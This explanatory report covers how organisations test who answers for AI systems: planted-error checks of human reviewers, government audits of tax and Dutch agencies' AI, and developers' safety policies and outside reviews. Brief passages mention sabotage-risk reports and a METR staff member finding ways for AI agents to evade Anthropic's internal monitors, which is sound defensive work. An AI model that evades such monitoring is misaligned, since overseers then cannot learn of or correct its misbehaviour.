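The reviewer caught 14 of 20 errors, or 70%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 48% to 85% (using Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The reviewer may be missing anywhere from about one in seven errors to half of them.

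A reviewer who really catches 80% of errors would score 14 or lower out of 20 about one time in five, so if the bank had set a pass mark of 80%, this score would be weak grounds for failing the reviewer. If ten equally good reviewers took the test, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of them scored this low. To measure a catch rate of around 70% to within 10 points either way, the auditor needs about 80 planted errors, or four batches like this one.

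The second row gives the false alarms. If an expert rereads the 49 ordinary complaints that the reviewer flagged and finds that the model had sorted 40 of them correctly, then the reviewer wrongly overruled the model on about 4% of the complaints the model got right. That rate is tolerable if a second look takes little effort.

The other nine were real errors. If the reviewer catches 70% of real errors too, the batch contained about 9 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 13 of them, and about four got through. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the number missed could be anywhere from two to ten. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier to spot, the estimate is too low.

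In this batch, 20 of the roughly 33 errors were planted. A reviewer who encounters that many errors may become more alert than usual, so the catch rate on an ordinary day could be lower. Planting fewer errors over a longer period reduces this problem but delays the result.

### Planting errors where people could be hurt

When a test adds a fake weapon to an airport scan, the real bag is almost certainly harmless. If the screener misses the fake, nothing dangerous gets on the plane. An organisation that tests its reviewers on live work should likewise never hide a real danger. A hospital that changed the AI's rating of a real patient from "urgent" to "routine", to see whether the nurse noticed, would be risking that patient's life. It could use an invented patient or an old case instead.

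Fake cases carry risks too. If the reviewer catches a fake complaint about a stalker, someone may call the police or freeze an account, so the software must block any follow-up action as well as the decision itself. Fake cases also take the reviewer's time away from real customers. If a proper check takes two minutes, 20 fake complaints take 40 minutes, during which a frightened customer may be waiting. The bank can run the test when the queue is short, or add staff to cover it.

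The bank should also treat reviewers fairly. It should tell them that it plants errors, but not when, even if knowing they may be watched changes their behavior somewhat. It should not discipline anyone based on 20 cases, given how often a good reviewer would score badly by chance. Before blaming a reviewer, it should check whether they had enough time to do the work.

Once the bank knows from the results that about four real errors probably got through, and that some may concern people in danger, it also has a duty to reread the 931 complaints that the reviewer approved. At two minutes each, that takes about 31 hours, and the bank should budget for it before the test begins.

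### From the reviewer to the executive

Laboratory experiments are good at isolating a single cause. If researchers randomly choose which doctors to tell that they bear full responsibility, they can attribute a large enough difference between the groups to that message. Such clean comparisons are rare in real organisations, because a firm that names an accountable person often changes its training, staffing and software at the same time.

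The results depend heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The other four all used experts doing tasks similar to their usual work. Experiments with online workers may therefore overstate both automation bias and how much accountability can reduce it.

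The larger gap is that nearly all these experiments test a reviewer, who looks at one case at a time and can compare it with the evidence. The accountable executive at a large firm may never see an individual case, only a monthly report, a budget and whatever problems her staff choose to bring her.

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) comes closest to her position. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources and asked them to sign off documents with built-in errors. They attributed the documents to an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. The label made no significant difference on average. But among the 23% of managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts, those who thought the work came from an AI employee caught 7 percentage points fewer errors than those who thought it came from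 a tool. They also held themselves less accountable and asked for further review more often.

An effect that appears in only one subgroup is more likely to be a fluke, so the experiment needs repeating. If the effect holds up, it is a problem for firms that list an AI agent on the chart to make its role clearer. Judging by the figures, managers in this subgroup caught only about 44% of the errors even when they thought the work came from a tool. These managers had the documents in front of them, but most executives would not.

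A test for an executive has to plant the fault in the information she uses. The auditor could give the head of complaints a practice version of her monthly report in which, as in the tabletop exercise, high overall accuracy hides poor results on safety complaints. The auditor would record whether she notices, what she asks for and how long she takes to act. The auditor could also show her the reviewer's real result of 14 out of 20. She cannot catch the missed errors herself, but she can hire more reviewers, send every safety complaint to a person or suspend the model.

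## Government audits of who is responsible for AI

Government auditors can read emails, minutes and approval forms that outsiders rarely see, so they can check whether a public body has made anyone responsible for its AI. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), which audits federal bodies for Parliament, chose the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) for the first in a new series of audits on the governance of new technology. It presented the results to Parliament in February 2025 in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office*.

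### How the auditors examined the tax office

The audit assessed whether the ATO had effective arrangements to support its adoption of AI. The auditors applied three criteria: whether governance was effective, whether the ATO had effective arrangements for designing, developing and deploying models, and whether it effectively monitored, evaluated and reported on its use of AI. Their review of governance concentrated on the two years to June 2024. They also looked closely at all 14 models the ATO deployed between July 2023 and mid-May 2024, and at a group of models that check claims for work-related expenses. Ten of the 14 assess tax agents by their clients' tax affairs.

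Ten auditors worked on the project, which cost about A$890,000. They read emails and other records, met staff and outside stakeholders, had staff walk them through systems, analysed selected models and considered contributions from the public.

The auditors also read two years of minutes from four senior committees. The executive committee had discussed AI five times, after other committees or the chief financial officer raised it. The risk committee had also discussed it five times, and the strategy committee had discussed the ATO's AI strategy three times. The ANAO found that reporting to senior managers about AI did not follow any defined and agreed arrangement.

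The auditors rated the ATO's arrangements "partly effective" overall and on each of the three criteria. This rating does not mean that they found models treating taxpayers wrongly.

### What the records showed about responsibility

In May 2024, the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) had 43 models of its own in production. None made fully automated decisions, but 13 took some automated action, such as sending a taxpayer a prompt or selecting a case for compliance work. The ATO's list of models included each one's name, group and running times, but not its purpose, its performance or how much it did automatically.

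The ATO had no complete inventory of its other AI either, and an organisation cannot name an owner for a system missing from its inventory. In September 2024, the ATO told the auditors that it used no AI beyond what it had already disclosed. A month later, it told a parliamentary committee that it had also used AI to process 36 million documents, in work that began in 2016. It had since retired the original models, but it later told the auditors it was using commercial software containing AI to extract intelligence from large volumes of data. This illustrates why auditors treat what staff tell them as weak evidence.

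For four of the 14 recent models, the ATO had not clearly defined roles in the design phase. It had defined roles for the development phase, but not their responsibilities. One committee's stated purpose was partly to "fulfil" the AI strategy, yet the ATO told the auditors that this committee had no formal role in it.

Since January 2022, ATO staff have had to complete a data ethics assessment for any new or significantly changed data activity, including AI. By August 2024, 32 of the 43 models (74%) had no completed assessment. This figure somewhat overstates how often the ATO broke its own rule, because some models were older than the rule. By the ATO's count, 24 models were new or significantly changed, and 14 of those (58%) had no assessment. The auditors thought the ATO had defined "significantly changed" too narrowly, so the true figure is between 58% and 74%, or close to that range.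 The ATO's framework makes senior officers answerable for ethical risks, but without an assessment they may not know about those risks.

Sign-offs were unreliable too. The ATO gave the auditors 33 documents setting out what the models were supposed to do, and 15 of them showed no evidence of approval. Yet staff had signed checklists stating that all 33 were "reviewed and accepted" before the models went live. Someone who later tried to establish who had authorised a model would find a signed checklist for a draft document. The ATO said it might have recorded some updates elsewhere.

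The auditors found no evidence that the ATO regularly monitored the performance of any of the 14 models once they were running. The ATO said technical measures were difficult to develop for ten of them, which look for patterns in unlabelled data. The senior official who owned the ATO's two AI-related risks also had no structured, regular reports on them, but generally met the risk manager every two weeks from June 2024. Without monitoring, the ATO relies on taxpayers or staff happening to notice faults.

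### The ethics panel that had never met

In November 2021, the ATO set up a Data Ethics Review Panel for issues that staff could not resolve or that needed further consideration. The panel was supposed to convene as needed, but by April 2024 it had never met.

The panel may have been idle because no issue was serious enough, or because the work that would reveal such issues was not being done. Suppose one assessment in 20 raises a dispute that staff cannot settle. If the ATO had assessed all 43 models separately, the chance of no disputes would be 11%. For the 11 models it had assessed by August 2024, the chance would be 57%, so the panel's inactivity would not have seemed unusual.

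At least one issue in the emails might have belonged before the panel. The ATO's data ethics team asked its data scientists for an update on an ethics assessment of the expense models in December 2023 and again in February 2024, but received no reply, although both teams worked in the same part of the ATO. The ANAO does not connect these unanswered requests to the panel, and the ethics team may have thought them too minor to escalate. Still, an ethics team has good reason to go to someone more senior when the people whose models it is supposed to check ignore it twice.

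Auditors elsewhere can look for the same pattern by comparing the number of meetings a panel has held to the number of issues that should have reached it. If it has never met, the escalation path is untested, and the organisation does not know whether the members remember they are on the panel, how quickly they could meet or whether the data scientists would accept their ruling. The ATO could test its panel by having the ethics team refer an invented dispute and recording how many days the panel takes to decide.

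### Recommendation 2 and the reply

The second of the ANAO's seven recommendations was that the ATO "clearly define and communicate" its organisational structures and governance arrangements for AI across the whole agency, including accountabilities and responsibilities for individual models and systems. The ATO agreed, in a reply that repeats the recommendation almost word for word as a promise, with no deadline or named officer. The ATO (2025) accepted all seven recommendations in full in a statement on the day of publication.

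A testable reply would commit, for example, to giving every model a named owner and deputy by the end of June, both of whom would know how to suspend it. The ATO did give dates for some related work. It had expected to finish its AI policy and risk guidance in 2024, but moved this to December 2025. It planned to have a full register of models and a system for monitoring them by December 2026. A follow-up audit could then ask for the register, pick five models at random and phone their owners.

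The ANAO lists ten improvements it observed during the audit, including a new AI governance team, a new data governance committee and a data ethics assessment of the expense models. It says it is unclear whether the audit prompted the improvements, and it did not check whether the ATO had carried them out properly.

The IRS, the US tax service, shows why auditors need to check whether an agency has acted on a recommendation it agreed to. In November 2024, its inspector general, TIGTA, recommended in *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024) that it speed up the creation of a new governance structure for AI, and IRS management agreed. Sixteen months later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the IRS's inventory listed 126 active uses of AI but was incomplete. The GAO also found that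 several bodies oversaw AI but none was responsible for AI investments across the agency, and that the IRS's governance processes for both 2024 and 2025 were interim. Cohn's *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the IRS had hundreds of uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The IRS may have made real progress on governance over those two years while its use of AI grew even faster.

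### What Australia's accountable officials answer for

The Australian Government's AI policy required agencies to designate accountable officials by 30 November 2024. The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) met the deadline by appointing its Chief Data Officer that month, although it had already used AI for years. The appointment gave a new title to someone who already held much of the responsibility, as owner of the data ethics framework and both AI-related risks.

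The role of accountable official is also narrower than it sounds. Under the policy, these officials answer for implementing the policy, not for what each AI system does. An official could meet every requirement, including publishing the transparency statement on time, while nobody answered for a particular model. An agency can give the role to an individual or the chair of a committee, or split it between several people.

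Agencies have filled the role of accountable official in different ways. At the AOFM, which manages the government's debt, the accountable official is the manager of data and digital solutions. The office runs on the Treasury's IT systems, so this manager might need the Treasury's help to switch off a tool. The National Archives has an accountable official for AI and a separate Chief AI Officer, who is responsible for speeding up AI adoption. The Department of Social Services has a Chief AI Officer, an accountable official and a governance committee chaired by its chief operating officer, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. In early 2026, the department listed most of the policy's requirements as "in development".

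An advantage of separating the two roles is that the person whose job is to promote AI does not also have to judge when to stop it. But staff who notice a fault now have at least two plausible people to tell. The ANAO's own accountable officials have a more specific duty to report high-risk uses of AI and their risk assessments.

Parliament's public accounts committee examined whether AI policy across the government was fit for purpose and called for a common framework (Department of the House of Representatives, *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use*, 2025).

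### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit assessed nine algorithms at nine government organisations against a common standard, whereas the ANAO examined one agency in depth. The Dutch government had no basic requirements for algorithms, so the court first developed its own, which it published in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). It then chose algorithms from different areas of government that were in use and either had a large effect on the public or carried a high risk of irresponsible use.

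The Netherlands Court of Audit found that three of the nine algorithms it examined met all the basic requirements (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). The court deliberately looked for risky cases, so the share that failed is a poor guide to Dutch government algorithms in general.

The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had both outsourced developing and managing their algorithms without agreeing with suppliers who was responsible for what. The identity office could not independently check whether its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly, and errors could lead to discrimination. Naming an official there would not have been enough, because that official would have had to take the supplier's word that the algorithm worked. The court recommended that organisations document their agreements with suppliers and continually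 monitor whether suppliers keep to them. Six of the nine organisations also did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data, so they might struggle to find out who had changed something.

The minister responsible for digital government took immediate action, but the court called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying" in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The court could publish that judgement, but it was up to the responsible minister to make the two organisations act.

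The court also warned that switching an algorithm off has risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

### Newer audits and missing inventories

In a wider review, *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about their AI. The organisations reported 433 systems that they were using or had used, and said they had not assessed the risks of more than half. Only 5% of the systems were in the public register. The court found that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The organisations supplied the figures themselves, so the true number of systems may be higher.

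Auditors cannot examine this many systems in detail. A minister told parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) that the court examines three algorithms a year as part of its annual audit. At that rate, it would need about 144 years to examine 433 systems. It can prioritise the most important ones only if it knows about them.

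The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined iTrechter, a police algorithm, in its 2026 audit of the justice ministry, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*. One police team uses it with number-plate cameras to pick out suspicious cars on motorways. The court checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each profile of suspicious behaviour before the police use it, and no profile may run for more than a year.

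This assigns responsibility more clearly than the tax office did for several of its models. But the police team did not track what happened after the algorithm flagged a car, so nobody could calculate how many alerts officers followed up or how many of those led to anything. A prosecutor asked to renew a profile would therefore have no figures on whether it had worked. The police had also not carried out a legally required data protection assessment.

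State auditors examined the use of AI at ten New South Wales agencies, all of which kept a register, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. But the auditors found that agencies did not consistently register every use or track costs centrally, as quoted in Inside State Government's *NSW agencies fall short in grants, consultants, purchasing cards and AI audit*. In the US, Virginia's watchdog found unclear rules for AI and no guidance on assessing its risks, Mirshahi reported in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* (2026).

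These audits come from places with auditors willing to look at AI, so they cannot show how common the faults are worldwide. But auditors found incomplete lists of AI systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the United States, which suggests that many public bodies first need to identify the AI they use.

### What documents can and cannot establish

Documents are good evidence of what an organisation decided, when it decided it and whether routine work happened. They are much weaker evidence of how people would behave in an emergency. Further findings from the tax office illustrate these limits for each of the five conditions.

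| Condition | What the auditors found | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Official policy made one deputy commissioner "personally accountable" for managing both AI-related risks | Whether a data scientist who found a fault would phone that person |
| Informed in time | The ATO did not review its cloud provider's security reports for two years | How fast an urgent warning would travel |
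| Authorised to act | The ATO retired two models in under a year | Whether anyone could stop one within an hour |
| Able to judge | For two expense models, the ATO reported success rates of 97.86% and 99.60% | Whether a senior official would see what these figures leave out |
| Answerable afterwards | The ATO could not find its internal auditors' earlier advice on AI governance | How an official would explain one taxpayer's case |

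The success rates in the table are the share of completed cases in which staff adjusted at least one claim after a review. They suggest that reviewers rarely waste time on cases the models select. But they cover only cases the ATO reviewed, so the models could miss half of all false claims and still have a 99% success rate. The ATO's regular reports also did not compare these rates with those from before it introduced the models.

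Poor records do not prove that people would respond badly. A small team that has worked together for years might phone the right person within minutes, even if no document names that person. An official at an agency with a perfect chart might still hesitate to stop a model that brings in revenue. Records are better evidence of whether an official could answer for a failure afterwards, because the official would need them to do so. If they are missing when the auditor asks for them on an ordinary day, they will probably be missing after a failure too.

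The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) tested the design of the Australian Taxation Office's controls and, where records existed, their operation. The Auditor-General, Caralee McLiesh, acknowledges that her office is still developing the capability for more technical audits of AI and needs investment in knowledge, methods and skills to "test more deeply how AI tools operate in practice". That would help auditors find out whether a model works, but they would still need some kind of exercise to find out whether anyone would stop a faulty one.

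The auditors could run a contact drill in which one of the 13 models that act automatically has supposedly started sending prompts to the wrong taxpayers. This would add little to the cost of an audit on this scale. Audit committees could ask their own internal auditors to do the same. Poole (2026), a deputy head of Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, told a forum for audit committee chairs in July 2026 that AI changes "the practical job of giving assurance". A chair who receives only policies and registers could ask when someone last tried to reach the accountable official, and how long it took.

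## Drills, audits and outside reviews at AI developers

Public bodies answer to government auditors, but the companies that build the most capable AI models mostly decide what to test, who tests it and how much of the results to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have released policies with promises detailed enough to compare with their later disclosures.

### OpenAI's safety drills

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) recommended safety drills at least once a year, to be called by an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group. The drills were meant to help staff build "muscle memory" for responding to a fast-moving emergency, and to help OpenAI learn how to stress-test that response against the pressures of its business and culture.

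The second purpose is unusual. Most drills test whether people can stop a system, but this one would also have tested whether they were willing to when stopping would cost the company money.

The framework contains two invented scenarios that could have been a starting point for a drill. In one, staff discover a prompting technique and forecast that a model still in training will reach the "critical" level of risk for cyberattacks within six months. They ask for an urgent review, the Safety Advisory Group accepts their evidence, the chief executive agrees, and work on the model stops until protections are in place. In both scenarios everyone agrees and the board overrules nobody. A drill on business pressure would need disagreement. For example, the facilitator could tell the chief executive that a rival will launch a similar model next week, give the advisory group worrying but incomplete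 evidence, and record who gives way.

The plan also had a weakness. OpenAI's leadership made the final decision on drills, although the board could overrule it, so the people whose resistance to pressure was in question could decide whether to test that resistance. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi wanted a stronger safeguard that would give each of four groups involved in risky decisions a "big red button" to halt things immediately in an emergency.

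OpenAI replaced the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and the new version lists "Deprioritize safety drills" among its changes. OpenAI said it was turning to a "more durable approach" of continuously assessing its safeguards and red-teaming them (attacking them to find weaknesses). This change doesn't necessarily abolish drills, but the new version doesn't make anyone responsible for calling them or set how often they should happen. Neither this version nor OpenAI's 2026 framework reports whether the company ever held a drill.

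Red-teaming is valuable because it can reveal, for example, that a user could trick a model into helping with a weapon. But it doesn't test whether the person with authority to restrict the model would hear about the trick on a Friday night, or would act on it three days before a major launch.

Some measures in OpenAI's 2025 framework test people, including how quickly human monitoring teams respond, how long staff take to fix a known jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), and whether reviewers act on warnings before significant harm occurs. These figures could be better evidence than one drill a year if OpenAI collects them from everyday work. But they cover the staff who handle warnings, not the executives who decide what to do about the worst ones. OpenAI also offers the measures as examples and doesn't commit to using them.

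Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive "or a person designated by them" makes all final decisions, including whether to deploy a model and accept the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend but not block a decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework identifies the accountable person fairly clearly on paper, but an employee with an urgent warning also has to know whom the chief executive has designated. A contact drill could check in minutes whether employees know this.

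OpenAI also loosened its promise of outside checks. In 2023, it promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations of dangerous capabilities. In 2025, it promised to work with outside evaluators only if it judged that a deployment needed deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible".

### Incident response under the new rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from 2026, explains how the company meets two newer sets of rules. As OpenAI describes it, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, calls for a framework for managing catastrophic risks, transparency reports on models, and reports to the authorities on critical safety incidents. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for a safety and security framework and a report on each covered model. Developers update a model's report if their reasons for accepting its risks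 no longer hold. The research organisation GovAI writes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that developers' voluntary policies served as a foundation for regulation, including SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

OpenAI has an incident response plan for AI safety. The company may learn of an incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then assess its severity and notify the "appropriate internal teams", and response teams investigate and contain it. The public framework does not identify those teams or give any time limits, though the plan itself may. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a warning would reach a decision-maker before serious harm occurred. OpenAI could publish its typical and longest times from first warning to containment, which would help outsiders judge this without revealing sensitive details.

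Two companies are responsible for complying with the rules, OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. This establishes who is liable, but it doesn't identify a person to contact in an emergency. For individual decisions, the framework refers to the 2025 rules, under which the chief executive or a designated person decides.

OpenAI also promises to assess, at least once every 12 months, whether the framework is adequate and whether it needs updating. This is mostly a design test. Under the EU Code it is also partly an operating test, because if OpenAI finds that it has not followed the framework, it must draw up a plan to fix the failure. The framework does not mention drills, but the assessors could easily add one.

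### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic comes closer to naming one person. Its safety policy has provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer since the first version in 2023. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, oversees resources, interprets the policy and handles reports that the company has broken it. The officer and the chief executive also give final approval to Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of Anthropic's models and are published every three to six months.

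The role has changed since version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer is responsible for | Reducing catastrophic risk, mainly by making sure the policy is effective | Implementing the policy |
| Incident exercises | Anthropic will write procedures for incidents and run exercises to check its readiness | None listed |
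| Who receives reports of noncompliance | The officer, with a route to the board if the report is about the officer | A choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the officer; also a board member if the report is about the officer |
| What the board hears | Regular updates on substantial cases and overall trends | Quarterly updates on reports, whether or not investigators substantiate them |
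| What the public hears | Periodic information on reports of noncompliance and other difficulties | Possibly a notice, if a substantiated report involves a material safety risk |

The change in the first row could matter after a disaster. An officer responsible for reducing catastrophic risk would have to explain why the policy failed, whereas one responsible for implementing the policy could say that everyone had followed it. Australia's accountable officials have a similarly narrow role. But the officer's listed duties are much the same in both versions, so the new wording may make little difference day to day.

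The reporting channel has improved. Staff who distrust the officer can now go to someone else from the start, and the board hears about complaints that the company has dismissed. However, the company no longer promises the public periodic information, although its Risk Reports must describe noteworthy departures from the safety measures in earlier reports.

The exercises in version 2.2 were directly relevant to stop authority. Anthropic was to prepare for three situations: pausing the training of a model that had reached a dangerous level of capability, a security breach involving model weights (the files that make up a model), and severe jailbreaks that might require it to restrict access to a model. Version 3.4 omits these exercises, but this does not show that Anthropic has abandoned them. Anthropic (2026) says on its transparency page that a separate document, the Frontier Compliance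 Framework, covers its response to safety incidents. Anthropic may have moved the exercises there, or may continue them without a public promise.

Anthropic's log of policy updates to May 2026 contains no results from any exercise. An exercise would clarify whether the officer can withdraw a model that customers are already using, which engineers on duty at night would need to know. The officer can presumably withhold approval before a launch, but the duties listed in version 3.4 do not include withdrawing a model after it. The list is not exhaustive, so the officer may have that power. The policy also does not cover what happens if the chief executive disagrees with the officer.

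### What a review of procedures can miss

Anthropic promises to have a third party check, about once a year, whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer might check whether internal experts commented on a Risk Report, whether the officer and the chief executive approved it, and whether the board received it.

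These checks are worthwhile, and they should catch faults like those at the Australian tax office, where checklists were signed for documents that had no evidence of approval. But a Risk Report could pass every step and still reach the wrong conclusion. The reviewer would also struggle to distinguish a careful officer from one who approves whatever the chief executive wants. If a careful officer sees four reports a year and would send back one in five on average, there is a 41% chance that the officer would send back none in a year. The reviewer would learn more by reading the drafts to see what changed because of the officer's comments.

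The policy that reviewers apply also keeps changing. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so a review of the year to the end of July would have to apply those five and the earlier version 2.2. Several of the changes were minor, but the first was a complete rewrite. Under the original policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

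Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable, among other aims. Zvi objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. The person who led the work defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and took "significant responsibility" for the change. Individuals at AI developers rarely give public reasons for such decisions. But readers can only dispute the reasons, and a procedural review would not assess whether they were good.

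Anthropic promised the yearly outside review in or before May 2025, the month it noted that nobody had done one for a policy of this kind. Its update log lists no published result through May 2026. The review may still have taken place, since Anthropic promised to commission it but did not promise to publish it. Unless the findings are published, only insiders can use them to judge the officer.

### Lapses that Anthropic has admitted

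In October 2024, Anthropic published some results from checking itself, listing four ways it had fallen short of the full letter of its policy during the first year. The list is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026).

- Staff finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- They changed the tasks in a test of how well models act on their own without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
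- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so the models may have seemed less capable than they were.
- Staff had not designed the evaluations in one domain to confirm the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for disclosing them voluntarily, particularly the third, which could have hidden a dangerous ability. But it was judging its own conduct, and it responded to three of the four at least partly by changing or clarifying the policy. For example, it extended the three-month interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams towards frequent evaluations instead of thorough ones. That reason is sensible, but an outsider should check such reasons, because a company can improve its compliance record by making its rules easier to follow.

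The four lapses were found in a review of how well Anthropic had kept to its policy, and none concerned the officer's ability to respond to an emergency. That kind of review reveals missed deadlines and missing steps much more easily than it reveals that nobody can reach the officer.

### What outside reviewers have found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has examined Anthropic's work several times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, so the reviewers could see what the public version left out.

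In May 2026, METR published a more critical review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) accepted this conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the release of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, including results from METR's own evaluations. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It recommended that Anthropic survey more of its staff about their use of the model, reword the questions and offer more finely graded answers. It also wanted evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

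Anthropic's policy gives the officer and the chief executive the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. METR, the outside reviewer, found the published evidence in this one too weak for its conclusion. The weakness was an unplanned test of the officer's judgment, a little like a seeded error. It would be unfair to say the officer failed, because the two executives may have known more than the report contained and METR agreed with their conclusion. But a board could reasonably ask the officer what other evidence they had relied on.

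Another METR project was closer to a live test. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. This tested the first step in the escalation path, because if an agent can evade monitoring, the officer may learn too late that it has misbehaved. The next step would be to let one of these attacks trigger an alert, then time how long the alert takes to reach the officer.

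### How internal auditors could test the officer

A developer could also run such tests through an internal audit function. Internal auditors are employees, but in a sound arrangement their head reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, and the executives they audit cannot dismiss the head of audit on their own. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy, but does not specify who conducts them or who receives the findings. If the reviewers answered to the Responsible Scaling Officer, that officer would control the assessment of their own work.

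The auditors would check whether the officer gets the information needed to decide whether a model is safe, has the authority to act and leaves a record that others can examine. They would not remake the safety decision themselves. The team would need both trained auditors and people who understand how developers evaluate models. People who understand model evaluation are scarce and may have worked on the company's models, so nobody should audit their own recent work. The team's tests of the officer's role might look like this.

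| Condition | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Ask 30 randomly chosen employees who the officer is and who acts in the officer's absence | Someone gives the wrong name |
| Informed in time | Send a mock report of noncompliance through each channel, after telling one board member | Nobody responds within the time limit |
| Authorised to act | Have the officer order a pause in a small training run while the chief executive is unavailable | The engineers wait for the chief executive's approval |
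| Able to judge | Give the officer a practice Risk Report in which the evaluations omit a basic technique | The officer approves it |
| Answerable afterwards | Pick a past approval at random and have the officer explain it from the records to directors who took no part | The officer has to rely on memory |

If one employee in ten would name the wrong person, a random sample of 30 employees has a 96% chance of including at least one who would. The practice report describes a lapse that Anthropic has admitted, so it would be hard to dismiss as unrealistic.

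Staff may lose confidence in a reporting channel if they think its messages are fake, so auditors should reveal each mock report as soon as someone responds to it. They should never invent an accusation against a real employee. Mock reports cannot show whether a frightened employee would use the channel. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing in AI, recommends tracking the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, rates of retaliation, and whistleblowers' satisfaction with the process. A count of zero reports would be ambiguous, as was the inactivity of the tax office's ethics panel. AIWI notes that Anthropic once informally gave METR information about the use of its channel, and calls for regular publication of such information.

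The pause exercise could also use OpenAI's idea of testing against business pressure, with a facilitator playing a large customer who threatens to leave. The auditors could then check the records of real launches to see whether the company set the launch date before the officer saw the safety evidence. If it usually does, the officer has to choose between approving the model and causing a public delay.

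Executives can deny internal auditors the staff or information they need, directors may ignore them, and the public rarely sees their reports. The auditors also know that a late launch may lower the value of their colleagues' shares. These are good reasons to bring in outside reviewers as well, if they are independent enough.

### Should developers choose their own reviewers?

Reviewers who work with a developer can see things that other outsiders cannot. METR had access to unredacted drafts and internal monitoring systems, and without that access the staff member could hardly have found those vulnerabilities. The expertise needed for such reviews is also scarce. A government inspector could demand the same files but might not know which evaluation results to doubt. Anthropic calls outside review of its Risk Reports an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist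 for it.

The company chooses its outside reviewer and can choose someone else next time, so a reviewer who wants to be invited back, or who depends on the fee, has a reason to be lenient. The company may also set the scope, which lets it steer the review towards its strongest work without dictating the findings. In 2024, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* complained that the procedure for important decisions amounted to little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding, and called for strong outside auditing as a check on them.

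Anthropic has since adopted safeguards for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Reviewing organisations cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the people who do the review cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, must approve the choice of reviewer and can request a review. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They must protect confidential information but can publish their concerns, including any about how Anthropic treated them.

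These rules have gaps. Anthropic's example of a reviewer to avoid is one whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that earned 90% of its income from AI developers might still qualify. Outside review is compulsory only if the Trust requests it, or if a report both covers a model capable of automating AI research and leaves important information out of its public version. The policy also sets no comparable independence standards for whoever conducts the yearly review of procedures, the review that comes closest to checking the officer's work.

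METR's criticism in May 2026 is some evidence that a reviewer can work closely with a developer and still be frank. But it is only one case, and METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, so it cannot show what a reviewer would do after finding something that might stop a launch.

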